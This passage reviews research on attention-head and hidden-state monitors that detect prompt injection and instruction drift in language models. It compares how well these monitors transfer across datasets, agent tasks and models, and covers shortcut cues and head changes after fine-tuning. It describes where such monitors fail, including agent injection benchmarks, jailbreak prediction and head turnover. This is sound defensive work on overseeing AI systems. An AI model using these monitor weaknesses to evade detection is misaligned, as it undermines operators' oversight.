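On the task it was trained for, Lookback Lens had an AUROC of 0.912 for questions and 0.888 for summaries, six or seven points higher than on the other task. These figures depend on somebody having already marked where each unsupported passage starts and ends, and a live monitor has no such marks. When Chuang and colleagues used eight-token windows instead, the AUROC was 0.871 and 0.853 on the same task but only 0.66 on the other one. A detector trained on one kind of instruction might do similarly badly on another.

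Moving the weights to another model is even harder, because the heads don't correspond. Llama 2 13B has 1,600 heads and the 7B model has 1,024. Chuang and colleagues ran both models on the same text and used linear regression to predict the smaller model's ratios from the larger model's. Given these predicted ratios, a detector trained on the 7B model had an AUROC of 0.806 on questions answered with the 13B model, compared with 0.933 for a detector trained on the 13B model.

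In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to new models more broadly. They trained detectors on five models and tested them on a sixth, rotating through all six. Lookback Lens averaged 0.515, which is close to guessing, and 0.571 after they matched up the heads. They also compared Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, and found a correlation of 0.04 between the readings of heads in the same positions for one hallucinated token.

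LEMON is a neural network designed so that renumbering the heads within a layer doesn't change its output. It reached 0.694, better than the other methods but still not very accurate. For now, an operator who wants learned weights will probably have to train them separately for each model.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also used the attention on the instruction, averaged over all heads, to predict whether a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model produce harmful content, would succeed. This predictor's AUROC averaged 0.585 over the six models and was below 0.5 for two of them. The better version of LEMON averaged 0.650.

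### Weighting two heads

Kawasaki and Lee apply learned weights to attention on the instruction itself. Their method, AttnDA, starts from the ratio of each head's attention on the instruction to its attention on the instruction and data together. It multiplies each head's ratio by a weight and adds up the results, and a higher total means that an attack is more likely. The weights come from Fisher's linear discriminant, a statistical method from 1936:

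weight = (μ_d − μₙ) / (σₙ² + σ_d²)

Attention Tracker uses these same means and standard deviations to select heads. The squared standard deviations are variances, and the full formula also includes a small constant so that heads with almost no variance don't get enormous weights.

Attention Tracker's own weights are effectively 1 or 0. For the made-up heads A and B from the previous section, the two methods give:

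| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, normal and diverted | 0.60 and 0.15 | 0.70 and 0.15 |
| Sum of the variances | 0.0016 + 0.0036 = 0.0052 | 0.0100 + 0.0064 = 0.0164 |
| AttnDA weight | −0.45 / 0.0052 ≈ −87 | −0.55 / 0.0164 ≈ −34 |
| Attention Tracker weight at k = 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention Tracker weight at k = 3 | 1 | 1 |

AttnDA gives head A about two and a half times the weight of head B, because its readings vary less.

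Learned weights can change which inputs are flagged. With these weights, the average score is about −76 for normal inputs and −18 for diverted ones, so a threshold halfway between them is −47. An input with readings of 0.25 in head A and 0.60 in head B would score −42, so AttnDA would flag it. An input with readings of 0.50 and 0.25 would score −52 and pass. A plain average of the two heads, as in Attention Tracker at k = 3, would reverse both results. With a halfway threshold of 0.40, the first input would pass with an average of 0.425, and the second would be flagged with an average of 0.375.

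AttnDA can also use a head that attends more to the instruction during an attack. If a head's mean rises from 0.10 to 0.16 and both standard deviations are 0.02, its weight is 0.06 / 0.0008, or +75. Attention Tracker would give it a weight of 0.

### From short prompts to agents

Kawasaki and Lee compared the methods on the five models that Hung and colleagues had used, after fixing a bug in the original code that misaligned the positions of the instruction and the data. They used deepset's short prompts and attacks from three other sources: emails to a simulated assistant (LLMail-Inject), outputs of software tools (InjecAgent), and agents' multi-step banking and Slack tasks (AgentDojo). The table shows the average AUROC over the five models, first with Hung and colleagues' synthetic sentences as training data and then with separate examples from the same source as the test.

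| Test data | Synthetic training, chosen heads | Synthetic training, learned weights | Same-source training, chosen heads | Same-source training, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

With synthetic training, the chosen heads were nearly perfect on deepset but little better than guessing on AgentDojo. AgentDojo's inputs are much longer, and in Llama 3 8B the focus scores of its attacks and harmless cases largely overlapped. Learned weights barely helped until Kawasaki and Lee trained them on AgentDojo. Choosing new heads with the same training data improved the result only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.62.

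The chosen heads were better on deepset and LLMail-Inject regardless of the training data, possibly because AttnDA sets each head's weight separately, as if the heads were independent. If 50 heads all respond to an oddly formatted message, AttnDA counts the same disturbance 50 times.

Kawasaki and Lee tried to correct for this by including the correlations between heads. For Qwen2 1.5B, which has 336 heads, that means estimating 56,280 pairwise correlations from a few dozen examples. When trained on AgentDojo, this version had a higher AUROC than ordinary AttnDA on AgentDojo (0.917 against 0.883) and deepset (0.940 against 0.811). But it did much worse on LLMail-Inject (0.513 against 0.858) and InjecAgent (0.411 against 0.836). Ignoring the correlations therefore seems safer when new data may differ from the training data.

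With training on one of the four datasets and testing on another, learned weights averaged 0.79 across all 12 pairs, and chosen heads averaged 0.75. In the three pairs tested on AgentDojo, learned weights scored only 0.62 to 0.65.

The evidence is also weakest on AgentDojo, where Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 samples to split between training and testing. Resampling the test cases gave a 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.00 for the learned weights' average of 0.94. The chosen heads' average of 0.62 is well below this range, so the learned weights' advantage on AgentDojo is probably real. However, the interval doesn't include the uncertainty from training on so few examples. When Kawasaki and Lee applied the same weights to the other three datasets, the intervals were wide enough to include the chosen heads' averages.

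### Heads that move the other way

To find out why transfer to AgentDojo failed, Kawasaki and Lee compared the head weights learned for Qwen2 1.5B on each dataset. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common.

The AgentDojo weights had a similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those from the other datasets, including the synthetic sentences. The other datasets' weights were moderately similar to each other, at 0.26 to 0.65. Noise from small samples lowers the similarity, but two random resamples of the AgentDojo data still gave weights with an average similarity of 0.80. So the agent tasks appear to rely on different heads than the other datasets do.

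On AgentDojo, 140 of the 336 heads (41.7%) moved in the opposite direction, giving a larger share of their attention to the instruction during an attack. They held 27.1% of the total squared weight, while such heads held at most 3.6% in any other dataset. Attention Tracker's rule excludes all of them, which is consistent with its AUROC of 0.44 for this model, even with heads selected on AgentDojo, compared with 0.88 for AttnDA.

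The weights of individual heads are less certain. About a quarter of the heads had no stable sign, keeping the same one in at most 75% of the resamples. The intervals for AgentDojo's similarity to the other datasets were also wide. Their upper ends reached as high as 0.46, which is still below 0.54, the lower end of the interval for its similarity to itself.

This is a reason not to assume that drift lowers attention to the instruction in every head useful for monitoring. Some heads might attend to the instruction more when it conflicts with recent messages. Learned weights could capture this, but only if they are trained on examples of drift in the kind of conversation the monitor will be used on.

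### Classifiers on hidden states

The main alternative to attention-based detectors is a classifier that uses hidden states, the vectors that represent tokens between layers. These vectors contain the information that heads have retrieved, not just the positions they attended to. They also remain available when the model runs with fast attention software.

Kawasaki and Lee trained logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state at the final input token. When training and test data came from the same source, the AUROC was 0.99 on deepset and LLMail-Inject, 0.91 on AgentDojo and 0.87 on InjecAgent. When they came from different sources, the AUROC averaged 0.58 over the 12 pairs, compared with 0.79 for AttnDA. They suggest that hidden states carry more detail about particular words, which makes it easier to learn patterns specific to the training data.

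Chuang and colleagues saw the same pattern in eight-token windows. A classifier on the 28th layer's hidden states fell from 0.973 on questions to 0.577 on summaries, while Lookback Lens fell from 0.871 to 0.661. With marked passages, the difference was small, and the hidden-state classifier transferred slightly better from summaries to questions.

The detectors also differed when they were used to guide the model's writing. At each step, Llama 2 7B wrote eight possible continuations, and the detector picked the one most likely to be supported. Lookback Lens raised the share of correct summaries on a new set of news articles from 49.0% to 58.6%, while the hidden-state classifiers didn't raise it.

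Hidden states can transfer well under other conditions. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) detect task drift, their term for a departure from the user's task caused by instructions in outside data. They run the model on the user's task alone and again with the data added, and take the last token's hidden state each time. They subtract one state from the other to get an activation delta, which removes most of what the two inputs share. They then classify the delta with logistic regression.

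In the best layers, the detector's AUROC was at least 0.99 on all six models tested, even though the test used kinds of attack absent from the training data. On a harder private dataset with longer documents, several languages and tool outputs, a detector for Phi-3 14B scored 0.934 before retraining and 0.989 after.

The subtraction may explain why Abdelnabi and colleagues' method transfers so much better than Kawasaki and Lee's classifier, but the training data differed too. Abdelnabi and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of varied examples. Even 5% of their training set was about 40,000 examples, while Kawasaki and Lee's largest training set had 546.

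Deltas would need some adaptation to detect gradual drift. In prompt injection, the model's state before it reads the data is a natural baseline. A drift monitor could compare each turn with the first, but the topic of the conversation would also have changed. The deltas were also about as large when the model ignored the injected task as when it carried it out. That suits a filter for suspicious text, but a drift monitor has to detect whether the model still follows its original instructions.

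### Position in the conversation as a shortcut

A learned detector can score well by picking up something that merely accompanies the failure. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, showed how easily this happens on AgentDojo by training a classifier on seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool output. The classifier used nothing from inside the model, yet its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98 in the usual test, where hidden-state classifiers scored 0.97 to 1.00.

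The usual test compares moments just after an injection with other moments in the attacked runs. When the researchers instead compared each of those moments with the same point in a run without the injection, the hidden-state classifiers' median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87 on applications used in training.

Kale and Vishwanath fixed much of this by adding runs without attacks to the training data, along with harmless messages in the same format as the attacks. Without any change to the classifier, the median AUROC on the matched comparison rose from 0.92 to 0.98, and false alarms on the clean runs fell from 59% to 17% at the default threshold.

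AttnDA's score of 0.94 on AgentDojo may partly reflect similar cues. Kawasaki and Lee took their readings at the step where the agent processes a tool result, which should limit differences in position, but an injection still lengthens that result. Length alone is unlikely to explain the 0.94, since Kale and Vishwanath's seven numbers reached only 0.65 to 0.75 in matched comparisons.

If a model breaks instructions more often late in a conversation, learned weights may reflect how late a reply comes rather than whether it breaks an instruction. To avoid this, the training replies that follow instructions and those that break them need to come from the same turns, as they do when choosing heads. A classifier given only the turn number and context length would be a useful baseline.

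### Detecting that the model obeyed

The choice of what to label matters as much as the choice of where to take readings. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* compares five detectors on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B and reports separate results for attacks the models obeyed and attacks they didn't. Each AUROC compares one group of attacks with the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Detector | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
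|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield, hidden states | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Exposure probe, hidden states | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield, a classifier trained to detect injections in prompts, did best on attacks that failed. Blatant attacks may be easy for both the classifier and the model to recognize, so the model refuses them. Attention Tracker did best on attacks that worked, which are closer to drift because the model stops following its instruction. The exposure probe also did better on these attacks, so reading hidden states does not by itself explain PIShield's weaker results on them. The two groups of attacks may also differ in wording and length, which could account for part of the difference in results.

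*BASIS* (2026) uses attention ratios from individual heads to train one detector for whether an injection is present and another for whether it succeeded. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* reports that the first detected injections perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.707 at telling which attacks succeeded, while the second reached 0.953. For drift, this favours labelling replies by whether they broke the instruction, not by whether the conversation contained something likely to cause drift.

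*BASIS* is also a compromise between choosing a few heads and weighting all of them. During training, it penalizes large weights, which sets many heads' weights to exactly zero and leaves the rest with different weights, positive or negative. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a detector that learns weights for the first tokens of the reply as well as for the heads. The token weights could help with heads that are active at only a few tokens, such as retrieval heads.

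### The cost of reading every head

In Kawasaki and Lee's measurements, both Attention Tracker and AttnDA raised peak memory from 1.7 GB to 9.6 GB for an input of 2,048 tokens. The classifier on hidden states needed 2.2 GB. The attention methods used more memory because the software stored every head's full attention map, a table with a row and a column for each token. Both detectors use only the last row, which contains the final token's attention weights.

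For 2,048 tokens, the numbers to store are:

| What the software stores | Numbers | Memory at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Last rows of three heads | 6,144 | 12 KB |
| Last rows of 336 heads | 688,128 | 1.4 MB |
| Full maps of 336 heads | 1.41 billion | 2.8 GB |

The measured increase of 7.9 GB is close to the memory that full maps for 1,024 heads would need. The memory for full maps also grows with the square of the sequence length, so at 8,192 tokens the 336 maps would need about 45 GB, while their last rows would need 5.5 MB.

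Running time is a smaller problem. AttnDA and Attention Tracker each added only a few milliseconds to the time taken to read the input. LEMON, which updates its score as the model writes, slowed Llama 2 13B by 6% to 8%. Its faster version added 2.6 milliseconds per token, of which the detector itself took 0.3. Extracting the attention weights and organizing them for the detector took most of the rest.

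Reading all the heads takes few more resources than reading three if the software keeps only the last rows. Obtaining labelled examples is likely to be the larger burden, since Lookback Lens needed one or two thousand, and a new model would need its own.

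## Changes in the active heads between tokens and prompts

A monitor applies the same few chosen heads, or the same learned weights for all heads, to every token of every conversation. This assumes that each head has the same function throughout. The assumption holds only partly for retrieval heads, the best-studied case.

### Active heads at each token

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* tracks these heads in five models during a needle test. The hidden sentence is "The magic word is" followed by a long random string, so the model can't have memorized the answer. As in the retrieval score, a head counts as active at a step if it copies the token the model is writing.

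The study compares sets of heads by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If heads 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active at one token and heads 3, 4 and 5 at the next, the sets share two heads out of five, so the overlap is 0.4. The fixed top 20 in the table are the heads with the highest average scores.

| Model | Heads active per step | Heads active at some point | Overlap with fixed top 20 | Overlap between neighbouring steps |
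|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, two sets of 13 heads with an overlap of 0.28 share about six, so more than half of the active heads change from one token to the next. The 238 heads include every head that copied at least one token.

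The overlap of 0.35 with the top 20 understates how many of the active heads are on the list. Even if all 13 were on it, the overlap would be only 13/20, or 0.65. A value of 0.35 means that eight or nine of the 13 are on it. The fixed list therefore includes about two thirds of the heads that are copying at a typical step, but more than half of the heads on the list are idle.

When the fixed list grows to 100 heads, the overlap for Llama 3.1 8B falls to 0.124. The highest possible overlap between 13 active heads and a list of 100 is 0.13, so nearly all the active heads must be on the longer list. In the other four models, the overlap is at least 89% of the corresponding limit. The turnover therefore seems to happen mostly within a pool of about 100 heads, which conflicts with the paper's conclusion that the active heads are not just rotating within a slightly larger pool.

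### Switching off the active heads

In another test, the researchers ran the model normally for each token to find which heads were copying, then discarded the token and ran the model again with those heads switched off. Llama 3.1 8B then failed the needle test at almost every text length and position. Switching off the same average number of fixed or random heads caused failures in only some cases.

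This comparison favors the momentary heads, because the researchers chose them knowing which token the model was about to copy. An answer also counted as wrong if it had a single wrong character. Still, the result suggests that a fixed list leaves out heads the model needs.

Other heads partly compensated when active heads were switched off. With five or more off, between 4.5 and 7 of the fixed top 20 started copying at the step with the most replacements. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were off. This could make a monitor's readings misleading, since heads on its list may become more active because copying is failing elsewhere.

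The model's last hidden state contains information about which heads will be active next. The researchers looked for a weighted sum of the hidden state's values that correlated strongly with a weighted sum of the heads' scores. The best pair had a correlation of 0.966 at the same step, 0.931 one step ahead and 0.915 two steps ahead. These figures apply only to the most predictable pattern across the heads, not to each head. A small neural network identified the individual active heads fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.86, but the researchers tested it only on the current step.

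### Questions that combine several facts

The researchers repeated the experiments on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several passages. Because the model doesn't have to copy these facts word for word, the researchers scored each head by the share of its attention on the relevant facts, excluding the attention sink and the most recent tokens. Different heads again scored highest at different stages of the answer, and ablating the momentary heads again reduced performance the most.

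They then compared fixed and momentary heads by using five heads to determine which parts of the context the model could use while it rewrote an uncertain passage of its answer. The five were either a fixed set or the ones the neural network predicted at that step. For Llama 3.1 8B, the momentary heads had an F1 score of 0.56, the fixed heads 0.51 and random heads about 0.37. In three other models, the momentary heads scored higher by less than 0.02, and in Llama 3.2 3B the fixed heads scored higher, at 0.54 to 0.50.

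So a fixed list provided most of the benefit, even though the active heads kept changing. Locating relevant text may only require some heads on the list to be active at the right moment.

### Active in every answer, but not at every token

Wu and colleagues found 12 heads that were active in every needle test. This can be consistent with the turnover, because a head counted as active in a test if it copied at least one token of the hidden sentence.

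Suppose a head copies each token of a ten-token sentence with probability 0.6, independently of the others. It will copy at least one token with probability 0.9999, so it will appear active in nearly every test, even though it is idle at four tokens out of ten on average. In a large group of such heads, the expected overlap between the sets active at neighbouring tokens is about 0.43, which is within the range for the five models.

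Both results can therefore be true, although the two studies also used different hidden sentences and mostly different models. The always-active heads remain a good core set for a monitor that reads a whole answer, but the inactivity of one of them at a single token means very little.

### From the prompt to the reply

Some of the change follows a pattern. In *PeekKV*, Go and Park (2026) wanted to shrink the memory a model keeps of its context, so they had to know which heads need that memory most. They scored each head by its highest attention weight on any one token of the prompt, excluding the sink and the most recent tokens. They ranked the heads by their total scores over the whole answer, then tested how well a single early reading predicts that ranking.

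A reading at the last prompt token had an average rank correlation of 0.58 with the final ranking. At the first token of the answer, the correlation was 0.77. On coding problems it was only 0.41 at that point, because the answers began with about five formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens a block of code. The correlation for these problems was 0.77 at the first token with content.

This is compatible with the active heads changing quickly from token to token. Go and Park measure how strongly a head attends to something in the prompt, while *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* counts a head as inactive whenever the token it attends to most is not the one being written. A head can therefore rank high over a whole answer and still count as inactive for many of its tokens.

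The shift at the start of the reply matters because Attention Tracker takes its only reading at the last input token. That is a sensible place to look for a planted command, which is already in the input, but the heads that matter there differ somewhat from those that matter during the reply. A drift monitor should probably take readings after the reply's opening formatting, even though this would delay the warning slightly.

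### The placement of evidence

Rearranging a prompt can change which heads matter even when its contents stay the same. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) tested Pythia-410M, a small model with 384 heads, on prompts containing 200 symbols, each a B or a C. The model had to choose between two arbitrary words, "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. The paper measured how much the model's preference shifted when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150.

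For each order of the symbols, they searched for a small set of heads that caused this shift. A good set had to remove the shift when they ablated the set, and reproduce the shift when they replaced the heads' outputs with their averages from prompts with the other number of Bs.

| Order of the symbols | Heads selected | Part of the shift removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 91% |
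| All Cs first | 12 | 66% |
| Alternating | 3 | 92% |
| Random | About 7 | 87% |

The one head selected with the Bs first is not among the 12 selected with the Cs first. For the three fixed orders, the search found the same heads with five different random seeds, but the prompts were identical each time, so this only shows that the search is repeatable. In the random order, where the prompts varied, the three sets the paper lists have six to eight heads each, and five heads are in all three. The two least similar sets share five of the nine heads found in either, an overlap of 0.56.

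The sets did not transfer reliably between orders. On the replacement test, a score of 1 means the heads reproduced the whole shift, and 0 means replacing their outputs was no better than leaving them unchanged. The 12 heads scored 0.96 on prompts with the Bs first, but the single head scored 0.13 on prompts with the Cs first. Differences in set size did not fully explain this, since sets of eight heads scored from −0.84 to 0.89 on orders other than their own. The sets transferred better to reworded questions, where ablating the original heads still removed 64% to 93% of the shift.

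Heads found with artificial prompts were partly useful on ordinary language. The researchers gave the model written reports and asked which of two states more of them supported, such as whether an item was open or closed. Ablating eight heads selected on symbolic yes/no prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 15.2 for eight heads selected on written reports and 0.8 for random heads. This is encouraging for methods such as Attention Tracker, which selects heads with artificial sentences, but suggests that realistic examples would find better heads.

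None of these prompts contained a standing instruction, and the model is tiny by current standards. But order changes in every conversation as new messages push the system prompt further from the reply, so heads selected on short prompts may not be the right ones to monitor 30 turns later.

### Different kinds of prompt

Most of the selected heads stay the same when the kind of prompt does. Zhang and colleagues used three separate samples of 128 questions to select 64 QRHeads each, and any two of the resulting lists had 50 to 57 heads in common. Heads' retrieval scores are also similar across similar tasks. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) reports cosine similarities of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.87 for Mistral 7B between the scores on two kinds of questions about documents. Those two tasks were the most alike of any pair in the study.

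Changing the prompt template affects some heads more than others. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks heads for ten roles in logical reasoning, such as reading a fact or selecting a rule, and compares one template with two alternatives. In Llama 3.1 8B, at least three of the top five heads for every role stayed the same. In longer lists of top heads, the overlap was mostly 80% to 100% for selecting premises and rules, but fell to between 40% and 70% for most of the reading roles.

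Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found heads whose output can be translated into words that name the task, such as "opposite" when the model has to give an antonym. On average, 73% of the heads found for a task were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples. These heads were more stable than the function-vector heads that Davidson and colleagues compared, most of which differed between the two kinds of prompt.

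When the model answered incorrectly, these heads also tended to be weaker and fewer of them were active. Strengthening their output corrected some of the errors. This signal is close to what drift monitoring requires, but it is in the heads' output, not their attention, and the tasks were mostly one-step questions.

A head that stays on the list can still respond to different signals in different prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2, one head that helps copy the right name received very different signals depending on which name came first. In Pythia 160M, the wording made more of a difference. A multilingual model used many of the same components in four languages, but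 some signals between them were specific to one language. A head's normal instruction share might therefore differ between French and English conversations.

### Windows, pools and calibration

The simplest way to handle heads that switch on and off is to average their attention over several tokens. Suppose a head attends to the instruction at 40% of the tokens in compliant replies and 20% in drifted ones. A reading at one token has an AUROC of 0.60. The average over 16 tokens reaches about 0.90 if the tokens are independent. Tokens rarely are, so a real monitor would need a longer window, but not so long that it averages out a brief signal.

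Researchers have tested averaging over tokens for other purposes. Go and Park used attention during the first part of an answer to decide what the model should keep in memory. When they used a single token, skipping the formatting raised accuracy from 0.610 to 0.811 on a long-context test. When they used eight tokens, skipping it made almost no difference (0.893 against 0.900), so a short window can largely replace a rule for recognizing formatting. In DySCO, Ye and colleagues use a moving average that gives 94% of the weight to the latest three tokens, and they report that it makes the method less sensitive to its settings. Chuang and colleagues averaged over eight-token windows to detect hallucination. The best window length for instruction drift is still untested.

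Whether a monitor should draw from a wider pool of heads is less clear. Almost all the momentary retrieval heads were among the top 100, which favors a wide pool. Requiring a head to be important in every example is also too strict. Li and Subramani (2026) found in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that components important in at least half of a task's examples typically covered 88.6% of what mattered in any one example, while those important in every example covered only 38.5% on average. Many of these components were feed-forward networks, though, so the figures for heads alone may differ.

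Longer lists of heads have performed worse in direct tests. In *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025), accuracy at ranking passages peaked with ten or fewer heads and declined as more were added. In the HotpotQA test with Llama 3.1 8B, doubling the fixed list from five heads to ten lowered the F1 score from 0.51 to 0.38, no better than random heads. Both methods combined the attention of all the chosen heads, so inactive heads could add noise. A monitor could instead read 100 heads and average only the highest few instruction shares at each token. This doesn't seem to have been tried for drift, and it would need its own calibration because the highest of 100 noisy readings is usually high by chance.

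Calibrating by type of prompt has the most direct support, but the evidence comes from research on prompt injection, not drift. Kawasaki and Lee found that their learned weights worked poorly on agent tasks until they trained the weights on such tasks. For drift, an operator could set separate normal ranges for prose, code and tool calls, and perhaps for early and late turns. Each range would require its own examples of compliant and non-compliant replies, and no study has tested whether the improvement is worth that effort.

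A monitor may need separate calibration for each system prompt layout. In Mistral 7B, Go and Park found a second attention sink just before the first line break of the prompt. That token received 5.5% to 8.9% of the attention in 12 of 13 tasks, while in Llama 3.1 8B no token in the same stretch received more than 0.6%. If the token is inside the system prompt, its attention counts toward the share given to the instructions, so moving a line break could change a monitor's reading even if the model's compliance stayed the same.

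## Fine-tuned and newly trained models

An operator who has found good heads to monitor will eventually replace the model. The replacement may be a derived model, made by training the old model further (for example, on chat data or longer texts), or a newly trained model, which starts from random weights.

In a fine-tuned model, the 11th head of layer 24 is the same head as in the original model, with somewhat different weights. In a newly trained model, a head's position within its layer doesn't indicate its function. If two heads in a layer trade places, along with the weights that process their outputs, the model computes exactly the same thing, so training is no more likely to put a function at one position than at another.

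### Retrieval heads in derived models

Wu and colleagues compared retrieval scores, which measure how often a head copies from a hidden sentence, between base models and their variants. The variants included a chat version of Qwen1.5 14B, a version of Llama 2 7B with its context extended from 4,000 to 80,000 tokens, and Mixtral 8x7B, which was probably built from Mistral 7B. Mixtral is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer has several feed-forward networks and uses only some of them for each token. Scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its variants, but below 0.1 between model families.

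The families could have similar heads despite the low correlation. Suppose two models each have a layer of four heads, with scores of 0.8, 0, 0 and 0 in one and 0, 0, 0.8 and 0 in the other. Each layer has one equally strong retrieval head, but the heads are in different positions, so the correlation is −0.33.

A high correlation can hide changes among the top heads. Suppose that 974 of a model's 1,024 heads have a score of 0, 40 have 0.4 and ten have 0.6. After fine-tuning, the top ten drop to 0.4, and ten of the 40 rise to 0.6. The correlation is still 0.96, because it mostly reflects which heads have nonzero scores. A monitor that tracks all 50 of those heads would still include the new top ten, but one that tracks only the old top ten would miss all of them.

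The correlation is also unaffected by changes of scale. If fine-tuning halved every score, the correlation would be 1, but a head that scored 0.15 would fall to 0.075, below the usual threshold of 0.1.

Counting which heads stay on the list is more informative. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on texts of 4,096 tokens and then on texts of 262,144 tokens. They trained three models at each of three head widths, where width is the number of entries in each of a head's queries and keys. The table adds up the counts for the three models of each width and covers only the heads that can attend to the whole context.

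| Head width | Heads in each model | Retrieval heads before long-text training | Kept afterwards | New afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| 256 | 48 | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| 512 | 24 | 15 | 15 | 4 |

Across the nine models, 51 of the 52 retrieval heads kept their role and 14 new ones appeared. An old list would therefore still be almost entirely correct, but it would lack about a fifth of the current retrieval heads, and nearly half in the models with the narrowest heads. Some of the 14 may not be entirely new, because the researchers had to scale up the earlier models' attention scores to test them on long texts, and this may not have revealed every head that could retrieve.

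Other kinds of fine-tuning may change attention heads more. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned all the weights of four small or older models separately on six datasets, then counted the induction heads. GPT-2 Small had between 24 and 26 whichever dataset was used. Llama 2 7B had between 49 and 61 for five of the datasets but only 15 for the sixth, a set of questions about short passages.

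Fine-tuning changed the attention patterns of Llama 2 7B only slightly on average, with a KL divergence of about 0 to 1 per layer, compared with about 7 to 10 in Llama 3.2 1B. A small average change therefore does not guarantee that a particular kind of head survives, though the evidence for this is a single outlier. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones that mattered most for the task.

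### Changed behavior without changed weights

The monitored heads need retesting after fine-tuning even if their weights haven't changed, because a head's attention also depends on the vectors it receives.

Tokui and colleagues repeated the long-text training with the heads' query, key, value and output matrices frozen. Of the 65 retrieval heads they found after ordinary training, 60 also passed the threshold after training with the frozen matrices. In the models with the narrowest heads, the number of retrieval heads still rose from 12 to 21. The heads started to retrieve because other parts of the model changed, including the feed-forward networks and some scaling factors applied to queries and keys.

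Instruction tuning also seems to change attention weights less than feed-forward weights. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this difference in the average changes between base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama models. An operator who looked only at the monitored heads' weights could easily conclude that the heads had changed little.

### Training a model to reason

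Training on long written reasoning can bring many additional heads into use. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) estimated how much each connection inside a model contributed to the model's output on competition math problems. They kept the strongest connections and counted a head as active if it was part of one. They called a head emergent if it was active after training but not before.

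The researchers first examined DeepSeek's distilled models, which are Qwen models trained on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. About two thirds of the heads active in the original models stayed active, and many others became active. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on written solutions and repeated the analysis every 100 steps. About half of the emergent heads appeared within the first 100 steps, and most of those were still active at the end.

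Reinforcement learning with GRPO, which generates several answers to each problem and reinforces the better ones, activated relatively few new heads and later dropped many of them. The number of new heads rose and fell with the model's reward. The final set was small and had little in common with the heads that supervised training added.

Some of this turnover may come from the method. A head just below the cutoff counts as inactive, so a slight change can make it "emerge". The two models also received different text, because each one's prompt included the opening of its own kind of answer.

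The ablation results are mixed too. Switching off emergent heads in the 1.5B distilled model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one of the contest's 30 problems. Doing the same in the 7B model raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The effect was clearest in the model trained on written solutions, where switching off about ten emergent heads reduced scores on every benchmark, often to nearly zero.

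When to retest the heads depends on the kind of training. In supervised training, the active heads may stop changing fairly early, so reselecting them once near the end could be enough. In reinforcement learning, the active heads can differ between checkpoints from the same run, so an operator would need to test the version that will be deployed.

Some models also let the user turn written reasoning off. Park and colleagues found that turning it off activated a much broader set of heads, even though the weights stayed the same. A monitor for such a model probably needs a separate normal range for each mode.

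### Models built around their retrieval heads

Two methods from 2026 use retrieval heads to modify a model, which could make these heads either easier or harder to monitor.

RetMask, the method in *From Interpretability to Performance*, generates two answers to each request, one from the normal model and one with its retrieval heads switched off. It then trains the model to prefer the first answer. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on HELMET, a set of long-context tests, from 46.40 to 48.68 at 128,000 tokens. Switching off random heads for the second answer instead raised it only to 47.04. For Qwen3 8B, RetMask raised the score from 44.73 to 45.62, slightly less than using random heads did.

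The training targets what retrieval heads contribute to an answer, but because it compares whole answers, it can also change other parts of the model. It may make the model rely more on its retrieval heads, which would suit a monitor that tracks them. The heads' usual attention could also shift, so the operator would still have to remeasure it.

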